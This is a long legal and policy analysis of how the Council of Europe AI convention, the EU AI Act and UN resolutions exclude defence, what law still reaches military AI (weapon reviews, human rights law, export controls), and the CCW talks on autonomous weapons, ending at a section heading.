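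Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions. The exemption is optional, so a party could still apply the treaty to its intelligence services. According to the Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), ordinary police work stays within the scope as long as national security is not at stake.

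Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system becomes available, it must in principle comply with the treaty, and so must its design.

Article 3(4) reads in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has no proviso about human rights, and a party does not have to invoke or justify it. If a police force tested a face-recognition program on crowds in a public square, the research exemption would not apply, because the test could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would not apply at all if an army ran the same test for a targeting system.

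The drafters took the sentence on national defence from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's founding treaty, the 1949 Statute, and changed only the ending, from "the Council of Europe" to "this Convention". Eight of the Council's ten founders had signed the NATO treaty a month before the Statute, but Ireland and Sweden were neutral and stayed out, so the organisation had good reason to leave defence to others.

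The missing proviso makes less legal difference than one might expect, because a state's other obligations continue whether or not the AI treaty mentions them. The Explanatory Report notes that international law still covers AI in national defence. The defence clause and the national security clause both exempt a party from the treaty's own requirements on oversight, remedies and reporting.

### Who asked for the exclusion?

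The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the text between April 2022 and March 2024. The published drafts show how the exclusions took their final form.

| Text | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of July 2023 | In scope; parties may restrict some principles where existing law already allows it | The same |
| Draft of December 2023 | Four competing clauses, all of which mention international law | Out of scope, no conditions |
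| Parliamentary Assembly's proposal, April 2024 | In scope; parties may restrict the treaty where necessary and lawful | The same |
| Treaty adopted in May 2024 | Parties need not apply the treaty, "with the understanding that" they respect international law | Out of scope, no conditions |

The scope article in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) was the committee chair's proposal, which the delegations had not yet discussed, so it does not show that states ever agreed to cover defence. In the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, the delegations were still choosing among three versions of the scope article and four of the national security clause. There was only one defence clause, to be added whichever version they chose, and it had none of the square brackets that marked disputed words throughout the draft. The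 whole draft was provisional, but states seem to have argued much less about defence than about national security.

The final national security clause is weaker than most of the December versions. Three of the four December versions covered only "essential" national security interests and exempted an activity only "if" it complied with international law, so a state that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption. The final clause drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which is much less clearly a condition.

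*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) reports that the drafting group settled the final compromises on scope at the last stage of the talks, which left the full committee no time for meaningful debate. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians that advises the organisation's governments. She could attend the full committee but not the drafting group, which was open only to potential parties.

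States' negotiating positions are mostly secret. In April 2025 the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works, including states' positions, are not publicly accessible (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). This is the Council of Europe's normal practice. In the 1960s its governments rejected a proposal to publish treaty negotiating records and agreed instead to issue explanatory reports that would not reveal any delegation's position. When some positions leaked in early 2023, the committee's chair objected that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The civil liberties group Statewatch has nonetheless published a compilation of some states' comments on the first draft.

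The clearest public claim about who wanted the defence exclusion comes from *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers. They write that the European Commission, the EU's executive, lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. The timing is consistent with their account, since EU negotiators reached their political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the same month as the treaty draft with the single defence clause. This doesn't show that the Commission acted alone, or that anyone needed persuading. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel also reportedly pressed for a narrower treaty, but on the separate question of whether it should cover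 private companies.

### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed signatures from 20 states and the EU on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine. China and Russia took no part in the negotiations and have not signed. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed individually.

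The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so even if four states had ratified the day after the October count, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

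The first binding treaty on AI has not yet entered into force, so no one is bound by its rules. Even if it had covered defence, it would not have restrained any army so far. Until it enters into force, those that have signed or ratified it have only the general duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 member states, to companies as well as public authorities. Under Article 2(3), it does not affect member states' powers over national security, nor does it apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whoever carries out the activity, whether a defence ministry or a private arms company. It also covers systems not on the EU market, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

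The word "exclusively" limits what a supplier can keep out of the Act. A company that sells an image-recognition program only to armies is outside the Act. If it also markets the program to police forces, it has to comply, although an army may still use the program for defence without regard to the Act. The EU's legislators explain this in recital 24, one of the numbered notes that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. They add that a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily.

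The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 24 of the same treaty rules out legislative acts in the common foreign and security policy, which includes defence. The AI Act is a legislative act based mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

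In recital 24, the legislators justify the two exclusions differently. For national security, they cite the member states' sole responsibility for it and its operational needs. For defence, they also cite Article 4(2), but add that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they consider the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already left out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added defence and national security to the exclusion in its position of December 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 mentioned only military purposes, but the final law used the governments' longer list.

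### The UN's mandates

The United States and China, the two governments with the most to lose from rules on military AI, each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that covers only non-military systems. The Assembly adopted the US proposal, resolution 78/265, without a vote in March 2024. It was the Assembly's first general resolution on AI. It encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a clause in its preamble limits that term to systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese resolution, on helping countries build AI capacity, followed in July with the same limit.

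The General Assembly applied the limit again in August 2025, when it set up two bodies in resolution 79/325 that deal only with the non-military domain. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and a global dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss how to govern AI. The panel can study how reliably AI recognises objects in general, which helps in judging a weapon, but it has no mandate to assess the weapon itself.

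The Assembly discusses weapons in its disarmament committee, which produces its resolutions on autonomous weapons. There may be good reasons to keep this work separate from its work on AI, since disarmament diplomats know the law of war and most AI officials do not. But the separation means the people discussing autonomous weapons cannot commission a study of them from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

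### Does the organisation lack the power?

When the European Commission (2025) proposed a Council decision on the Framework Convention, it described the defence exclusion as "in line with the Statute" of the Council of Europe. The Statute explains the wording of Article 3(4), but it may not explain the decision to exclude defence. The December 2023 draft already excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", so the exclusion existed before the negotiators borrowed the Statute's wording.

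The treaty also lets parties exempt national security, which the Statute does not exclude. Ævarsdóttir stresses that the Council of Europe's powers are not limited in this area, and that its human rights convention allows states to restrict certain rights for national security only where the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. If a lack of power were the main reason for the exclusions, the negotiators would probably have excluded only defence, but they provided exemptions for both.

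Even on defence, the Statute has not stopped the Council of Europe from making law that affects armies. States drew up the European Convention on Human Rights within the organisation a year after signing the Statute, and Article 15 of the Convention expressly provides for war. In 2023, the Parliamentary Assembly also adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which supported a ban on those that operate completely outside human control and limits on the rest. However, the Assembly considered the CCW the right place to negotiate these rules, which lends some support to the view that the Council of Europe was the wrong forum.

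The EU has a stronger case for leaving out defence, because its treaties give it no power to legislate on defence policy. Even so, its 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. This is binding EU law, but it restricts only how the EU spends its own money, so a member state can still build the same weapons from its national budget. The EU could probably have attached a few similar conditions to military AI, but it could hardly have applied the whole AI Act to armies.

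The UN Charter, by contrast, expressly allows the General Assembly to consider the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments. The Assembly could therefore have included military AI in resolution 78/265 or in the panel's mandate. A lack of legal authority does not explain the omission.

### Sovereignty and secrecy

States treat defence as a core part of sovereignty and keep much of it secret. Applying the Framework Convention to defence would have been awkward on both counts, because each party must ensure that people can get enough information to contest an AI system's decision, have its compliance overseen, and report to the other parties. Such disclosures by an army could help an enemy, which is the same risk that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections.

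States have good reason to keep some defence information secret, but a treaty can allow that without excluding defence altogether. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, for instance, applies to national security but permits exceptions. The December 2023 draft of the AI treaty included a similar option, which would have let a party restrict particular provisions where necessary to protect essential security interests.

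Sovereignty explains more of the final text than secrecy does. If a state may depart from the treaty only when "necessary", a court, a parliament or the conference of the parties may eventually ask whether the departure was necessary. With a blanket exclusion, that question does not arise under the treaty. One of the four national security options in December 2023 went further and would have protected whatever measures a party "determines are necessary". The negotiators did not adopt that wording, but it shows that at least one delegation wanted each state to decide for itself what was necessary.

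### The law of war as a substitute

The most respectable justification, given in Recital 24 of the AI Act, is that international law already governs military AI. The law of war has detailed rules on attacks, and a law designed for hiring software and medical devices would add little to them. It might even do harm, because requirements for accuracy or human oversight that suit a bank could be meaningless in combat, and having to follow two sets of rules might make an officer worse at following either.

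This is a decent argument for separate rules, but it does not justify an exclusion as broad as "matters relating to national defence". Armies also use AI to choose recruits, monitor staff and schedule repairs in peacetime, when most of the law of war does not apply. The rules on distinction and proportionality, for example, do not protect a soldier who misses a promotion because of a faulty program.

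The argument also proves too much. Human rights law already governed civilian AI before the Framework Convention, and the drafters acknowledge in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report that they did not intend to create new human rights. They wanted to help states apply existing obligations to a new technology. Governments that thought this worthwhile for welfare offices and courts can't dismiss it for armies merely because armies have existing obligations too. (Whether the law of war is sufficient for autonomous weapons is a separate dispute, which has run through the UN talks.)

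### Winning signatures

A treaty with exclusions may attract states that would reject it otherwise. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* takes this view, describing the exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The Council of Europe had thought along these lines from the start. In a feasibility study of 2020, its experts listed three advantages of a framework convention, with broad principles instead of detailed rules, and one was that states would be more willing to become bound. (The others were that detailed obligations might be premature and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.)

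The list of signatories is consistent with this. Ukraine signed in May 2025, in the middle of a drone war, and probably would not have done so if the treaty had required it to assess and document the effects of its military AI on human rights. Israel and the United States would presumably have been hard to persuade too. The UN's experience is similar. Resolution 78/265 passed without a vote, while resolutions on autonomous weapons go to a vote and some states oppose them.

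But no one can know how many states would have signed a treaty that included defence, and because the records are confidential, we can't tell whether any state threatened to walk away. Iceland, Norway and Switzerland might well have accepted a qualified clause. The exclusion has also done little for ratification, since the treaty has had only one in more than two years. At most, the exclusion removed one of several obstacles, and it left some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside the treaty.

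### Freedom of action

The least flattering explanation is that armed forces want to use AI without new restrictions. This motive is hard to distinguish from a concern for sovereignty or secrecy, because all three lead a government to support an exclusion. But a government worried only about secrecy should accept duties that reveal nothing, such as an internal risk assessment that it never publishes, whereas one that wants to avoid restrictions should refuse even those.

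The adopted text looks more like the second case. A month before governments adopted the treaty, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed a compromise in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). It would have deleted Article 3(4), the blanket exclusion of national defence, and let each party restrict the treaty where necessary for national security or defence, provided that it complied with international law. Armies would have kept considerable freedom, but governments would have needed a reason for each restriction. The governments kept the blanket exclusion.

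That is suggestive, but the governments had another reason to refuse. The drafting group had just finished a difficult compromise on scope, and reopening it could have lost them the whole treaty. Ævarsdóttir herself decided not to propose an amendment on private companies because she thought restarting those negotiations was unrealistic.

The wish for freedom also describes some governments better than others. Within the CCW, a group of European states had already proposed the same combination of bans and limits on autonomous weapons that the Assembly endorsed in 2023. These states were willing to discuss restraints on their own armies, but in a forum where Russia and the United States would have to discuss them too. If Altmann is right that states follow one another in adopting autonomous weapons out of fear, it is rational for a government to refuse limits that bind only itself and its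 allies, even if it would welcome limits on everyone.

That last motive and the wish for signatures probably explain more than a lack of legal power does. Both apply to all three organisations, whereas that lack is a serious obstacle only in the EU. Without the negotiating records, this is an inference from the texts and from who signed them.

### The critics' case

Babická and Giacomin accept that the Council of Europe's human rights framework still applies to defence, but they argue that the treaty's absolute exclusion of defence leaves a considerable gap in protection. This worries them particularly because AI is used extensively to develop autonomous weapons. Article 3(4) does not change what is lawful, as its defenders can point out, but it withholds the extra protection the treaty was meant to provide. A person harmed by a welfare agency's software would gain a right to information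 and a complaints procedure designed for AI, while someone harmed by an army's software would have to rely on older remedies. Those remedies may be of little use if the victim cannot find out that a program was involved.

The two lawyers also dispute the reliance on the Statute. Article 1 excludes defence but also gives the Council of Europe responsibility for human rights, so in their view the exclusion covers matters such as military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations, not the rights of people whom armies affect. This argument is persuasive for a military database of civilians but weaker for autonomous weapons, because the lawyers themselves list weaponry as an excluded matter. A defender of Article 3(4) could accept their whole reading of the Statute and still conclude that the treaty had to leave out drone design.

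A further objection is that military inventions often find civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly, and by then engineers have designed them without any of the treaty's safeguards. The EU's legislators address this in recital 24 of the AI Act, which brings a system into scope when someone uses it for a civilian purpose. The Council of Europe's drafters take a similar approach to "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and security purposes. This helps the later civilian users, but correcting a design at that stage may be expensive, and it does nothing for the people the system affected while it was military.

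Many critics would have accepted an exception with conditions. In an open letter before the last round of talks in March 2024, civil society groups and academics urged the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked that any exemption have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Article 3(2) of the final text refers to human rights law, which already contains those tests. Ævarsdóttir argues that referring to obligations outside the treaty does not change the nature of the exemption, and that parties do not have to report on their use of it. She seems right, because the reference only restates obligations that states already have, and the treaty gives no one the task of checking whether they meet them.

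Governments could also stretch the terms "national security" and "defence". Babická and Giacomin note that NGOs and UN experts have already documented governments using national security arguments to avoid respecting human rights in the field of AI. The drafters tried to limit this by keeping ordinary law enforcement within the treaty's scope, but only "if and insofar as" national security is not at stake, and in practice the government concerned is the first to judge whether it is. They set no such limit for defence. A state could describe the surveillance of a border region as defence, and the treaty has no definition of the term that other parties could use to dispute this.

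The best reply to the critics is that a treaty that demanded more might have had fewer signatories, and that states can add further instruments to a framework convention later. Parties are also free to do more than the treaty requires. Babická and Giacomin therefore ask them to apply its principles to defence as far as possible, which a government could do through its own laws. By 23 October 2026, the EU, Norway and Ukraine had attached declarations to the treaty, but none of these extends it to defence. All three explain how they will deal with private companies, and the EU and Ukraine also state where the treaty will apply on their territory.

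## What law still reaches military AI when defence is excluded?

An army in the EU that is outside both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty must still follow the law of war, human rights law and its country's own statutes, and its suppliers may need export licences. Which rules apply depends mostly on who is using a system and for what, so the AI Act can start and stop applying to the same program several times.

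### One model, four uses

Suppose a company in an EU country trains a model to find people and vehicles in aerial pictures, and sells it to mountain rescue teams. The national army retrains a copy to recognise rocket launchers and installs it on an armed drone. Later the army removes the weapons and lends the drone to the border police for a month. Finally, the company sells the model to an army outside the EU.

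| | Mountain rescue | Military drone | Border police | Foreign army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with few duties | No | Yes, as high-risk | No |
| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Yes for public services; for other companies, each party chooses how | No | Yes, unless national security is at stake | No |
| EU dual-use export control | Only if the model leaves the EU | Only if it leaves the EU, and then usually as arms | Only if it leaves the EU | Sometimes for the civilian version; arms licensing for the military one |
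| Human rights law | Yes | Yes, with disputed reach abroad | Yes | Yes for the buyer; disputed for the seller |
| Law of war | No | Yes | Not in peacetime | Yes |

The AI Act requires little of the rescue model because most of its duties apply to listed "high-risk" uses. The list includes deciding which emergency gets help first, but not spotting a lost hiker in a photograph. The Council of Europe's treaty would add little, since the EU has decided to implement it only through the AI Act and other EU law, as Stoyanova points out.

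The AI Act doesn't cover the army's copy, though it still covers the company's civilian version. The law of war applies to the drone, and so does human rights law, even on a training flight over the army's own country. Human Rights Watch argues that developing autonomous weapons with AI would probably require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy. That is plausible for a weapon that recognises people, but less so for one trained on pictures of rocket launchers.

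The month with the border police brings the drone back under the AI Act, because the high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to detect people in border control. The police would have to make sure that the model meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, which could be difficult if the army keeps its training data secret. (The Act's duties take effect in stages, some of them after 2026.)

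A government might reply that guarding the border is a matter of national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* stresses that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. EU data protection law has a similar exception, but the EU's Court of Justice does not let governments set EU law aside merely by claiming national security.

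The rules on force also change at the border. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant on sight, but police may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for example to save a life. An armed drone that fired at anyone who matched a description would therefore almost certainly be unlawful in policing.

The export rules depend on which version the company sells. The military version is probably a military item, because the EU governments' common list includes software specially designed or modified for military use. If so, the company needs a national arms licence. Under criteria adopted in 2008, the governments must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the item in serious violations of the law of war. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the first binding instrument on the global trade in conventional arms, according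 to the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Initial Reports* (2022). It requires a similar assessment for complete weapons such as combat aircraft and missiles, but it probably does not cover a model sold on its own.

The civilian version falls under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporting includes emailing software abroad. The company needs a licence for anything on the EU's control list, but an ordinary image-recognition model is probably not on it. For unlisted items, the company mainly needs a licence when it knows, or the authorities tell it, that the item may go into weapons of mass destruction, or into military equipment in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can add their own controls, but without them the company could send its rescue model to most of the world's armies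 without a licence, and the buyer's engineers could retrain it.

### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

An army that adapts an AI model and an army that buys the adapted version may both have to check in advance that they can use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This obligation applies in peacetime.

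In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) explains that reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, such as the rule on blinding lasers. If there is none, they apply the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

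A reviewer can approve a weapon for some conditions and not others. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could approve it only for the conditions in which it performs well, and commanders would receive a checklist.

A review can also cover software that is not part of a weapon. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems propose people and buildings as targets, and humans make the final decision. Buchan still counts these systems as means of warfare because they directly affect an army's ability to attack. On this view, Article 36 covers many decision-support systems that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its policy would not require a review of a targeting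 program like Maven unless it treats the program as part of a weapon system.

Which states must conduct legal reviews is partly disputed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not among them. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. The ICRC considers legal reviews critical for every state, and derives a duty to conduct them from the Geneva Conventions' general obligation to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan thinks this obligation requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during its study and development, when changing a design is cheapest.

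Compliance appears to be poor. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. SIPRI (2017), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, described the review procedures of nine. Fourteen states took part in a forum on the subject in 2015, according to the UK Government (2016). Others may conduct reviews in secret. Israel's practice is unclear. Buchan lists it among the countries that carry out reviews, but according to an article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, it does not.

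Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a state has reviewed a weapon rigorously. During the negotiation of Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025). Each state therefore judges its own weapons, and other governments may never find out if it breaks the law by skipping the review.

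### When the software changes after the review

Legal review under Article 36 suits an artillery shell better than a neural network, because a shell doesn't change after lawyers approve it. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service, since the supplier keeps updating it.

An update can help a model find more military targets but also put more civilians at risk. Suppose the drone's first model misses 10% of rocket launchers and mistakes 2% of civilian vans for launchers. After retraining on pictures of snow, it misses only 5% of launchers but mistakes 4% of vans for them. The share of vans in danger has doubled since the lawyers approved the model.

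The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. The UK promises one after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to extend its reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a "material" change, judged case by case. For example, a change that makes a drone lighter and reduces its fuel use would not require one.

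Buchan's threshold is sensible for fuel consumption but harder to apply to a neural network, because the army may not know whether a change was material until it has repeated most of the tests. Reviewers could set limits in advance, such as a maximum error rate for vans, and require any update that fails the same tests to return for review. But this would cover only the situations tested, and the company may hold much of the data. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can prevent companies from sharing it with the state.

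A weapon that keeps learning after activation is a harder case, because it could change between the review and the strike without anyone updating it. The ICRC considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal, if its user can no longer understand or predict what it will do.

### Human rights law in war

Human rights law continues to apply in wartime and, unlike Article 36, prescribes a remedy for the people a weapon harms. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. Article 15 lets a state suspend some rights in a war or emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the state may suspend Article 2 only for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war".

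The main difficulty is jurisdiction. A state owes the Convention's rights only to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means its own territory and places it controls abroad. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), about the five-day war of 2008, the European Court of Human Rights held that people under attack during the active fighting were not within Russia's jurisdiction. It reasoned that armed forces fighting for control of an area in a "context of chaos" do not control it. Russia still had a duty to investigate deaths, but the Court would not rule on the bombing and shelling themselves.

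The European Court of Human Rights took a very different view in July 2025, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which covers Russian attacks in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 and the shooting down of flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner. The judges found that Russia had carried out extensive and strategically planned attacks that were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos", and had thereby exercised authority over the people it attacked, even in places it never held.

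*The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025) reports that the Court also held that the law of war never completely displaces the Convention, and read the two together. The judges accepted that mistakes are common in war, but asked whether the attacker had taken all feasible precautions. Russia could not rely on the exception for lawful acts of war because it had not suspended any rights under Article 15.

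Khachatryan believes the judgment closes the loophole that the 2021 case seemed to create. That may be too optimistic, because the judgment concerned a years-long campaign to take over territory, and a government could argue that a single strike or a short defensive war is different. Even Latvia and Spain, which supported Ukraine, warned the judges that a broad rule would leave governments unsure of their obligations when they used force legitimately. The Geneva Academy, a research centre, argued for a wider reading. The Court had already accepted jurisdiction over helicopter fire across a border, and the Academy saw no reason to treat an isolated drone strike differently.

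Autonomous weapons might make jurisdiction easier to establish. Somebody has to choose a target profile, a search area and a time limit before launch, and a state that made those choices in an office would struggle to argue that the chaos of battle ruled out jurisdiction.

Outside Europe, the main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose parties include the United States, Russia and Israel. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it, addressed autonomous weapons in *General comment No. 36* (2018). States may not suspend the right to life even in armed conflict, and must consider it whenever they develop, buy or sell weapons. In the committee's view, states should not develop and use autonomous weapons unless someone has first established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. That puts the burden of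 proof on the state that wants the weapon. The committee also asks states to disclose their criteria for lethal attacks unless there are compelling security reasons not to. For an autonomous weapon, those criteria would presumably include the target profile.

General comments are influential but not binding. The committee also interprets jurisdiction more broadly than the European Court does, extending the right to life to people abroad whom a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory.

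### What a court could order

The European Court can find that a state has violated the Convention, award compensation and sometimes order specific steps. In 2025 it ordered Russia to release people it was unlawfully detaining and to help set up an international mechanism to find and return Ukrainian children. It postponed its decision on compensation. The Court can also issue urgent interim orders. In March 2022 it told Russia not to attack civilians, but the order had no visible effect on the war.

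If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, the Court could decide that the state had breached Article 2 by using a weapon that could not tell a van from a launcher, or by activating it in a town. The state would then have to prevent similar breaches, but the Court normally lets the government choose how, perhaps by changing its rules for using the weapon or by withdrawing it. The Court cannot ban a type of weapon for all states, convict a commander or send anyone to enforce its judgment.

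The European Court of Human Rights also acts late. Somebody has to bring a complaint, usually after trying the national courts, so the Court practically cannot review a drone that has not yet been used. Its judgment on MH17 came eleven years after the crash. The Court has no power over Russia's actions after 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot rule on the drone strikes on Kyiv in December 2026. It also has no power over the American, Chinese or Israeli armed forces, because those states are not parties. Russia remains a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the UN Human Rights Committee can only give its views on a complaint, not a binding judgment.

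The Court can counter secrecy by drawing inferences from it, as it did when Russia refused to cooperate and kept independent observers away. It might similarly draw inferences against a state that withheld its drones' records. Altmann's inspectors could not achieve as much without a treaty.

National courts can act sooner, but judges are often reluctant to overrule a government on defence. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of the risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the law of war. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. A court could probably treat the export of an AI targeting model in the same way, if the export needed a licence.

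### Do civilian standards spread to armies?

Armies increasingly buy AI from companies that also have civilian customers, so civilian rules might indirectly influence military systems. The AI Act covers products that companies sell to both police and armies, which gives those companies some incentive to follow its rules in their military systems too. The documents a company prepares for civilian regulators could also help the lawyers who review weapons that use its AI.

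In 2023 the Pentagon published a Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments for its own projects, which borrows from a civilian risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and from an engineering standard for ethical design. It adopted these voluntarily and can drop them at any time. It also took them from standards bodies, not from suppliers following civilian law.

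The war in Ukraine is a better test of shared suppliers, and the result is discouraging. Both armies have flown large numbers of camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which builds in limits on where and how high they can fly, partly to satisfy civilian aviation rules. Russian programmers distributed altered software that removes those limits. Some Russian attack drones contain Raspberry Pi computers, which are also civilian products, and whatever standards those computers meet have not kept them out of weapons.

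There is no well-documented case of the AI Act changing how a weapon works. The Act seems most likely to influence military systems where an army wants the same things as a civilian customer, such as reliable software, good records and protection against hackers. An army has little reason to keep a restriction that gets in its way, and it can pay for a separate version without one. Civilian standards also contain no rules on choosing targets for an attack, so even a company that applied them faithfully to its military products would get no guidance from them on human control.

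## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed since 2013?

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but each army decides for itself what that law requires of a machine that picks its own targets. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been trying to reach a common answer in Geneva for thirteen years. They agreed on eleven principles in 2019 and on a few pages of draft rules in September 2026, but neither text is legally binding.

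### Six years to reach eleven principles

In November 2013 the parties decided to hold an informal meeting of experts, with a mandate only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Engineers, lawyers and officers gave presentations, and the chair summarised the discussion on his own responsibility, so the summaries did not commit any government to anything. The 2016 meeting recommended a formal group, which the parties created that December at their five-yearly review conference.

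The Group of Governmental Experts adopts its own reports, and under the consensus rule a single party can keep a sentence out of them. It first met in November 2017, after states' unpaid contributions had forced the UN to cancel a session planned for August. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The parties endorsed all eleven that November. In brief:

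1. The law of war applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. Interaction between people and machines, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use is lawful.
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
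5. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, as far as their obligations require.
6. States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider hacking, physical security, terrorism and proliferation.
7. Designers, testers and users should assess risks and reduce them.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law of war.
9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
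10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

An army could follow all eleven principles without giving up a weapon or changing where it uses one. Several restate existing law, and others are advice on how to conduct the debate. The principle on human-machine interaction came closest to adding something new, but it allows the amount of interaction to vary with the weapon and the situation, and it does not require human control. The principles mention proliferation once, as a risk to consider.

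But Russia, the United States and China had accepted the same sentences as governments that wanted a ban, and later drafters built on them. The sentence about accountability, for example, was still in the December 2025 draft, almost word for word.

### From possible measures to elements of an instrument

In 2021 the group tried and failed to agree on what should follow the principles. The review conference that December kept the talks going and told the group to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus, with the CCW's existing protocols as one example. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with this decision.

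The group took its next substantive step in May 2023, when it adopted a report under which states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) explains. Under the report, states should also restrict the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an operation, where necessary. These limits were more specific than anything in the guiding principles, but "where necessary" left the army concerned considerable discretion over when to apply them.

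In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). "Elements" are the building blocks of an agreement rather than its finished articles. An "instrument" could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and "without prejudging its nature" let governments that disagreed about which it should be work on the same text.

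The compromise allowed drafting to begin, but it also made the choice of verbs contentious, because "shall" suggested a treaty that some governments did not want and "should" could make an existing legal duty look optional. During the final week of talks in 2026, France and Portugal were still reminding other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the others

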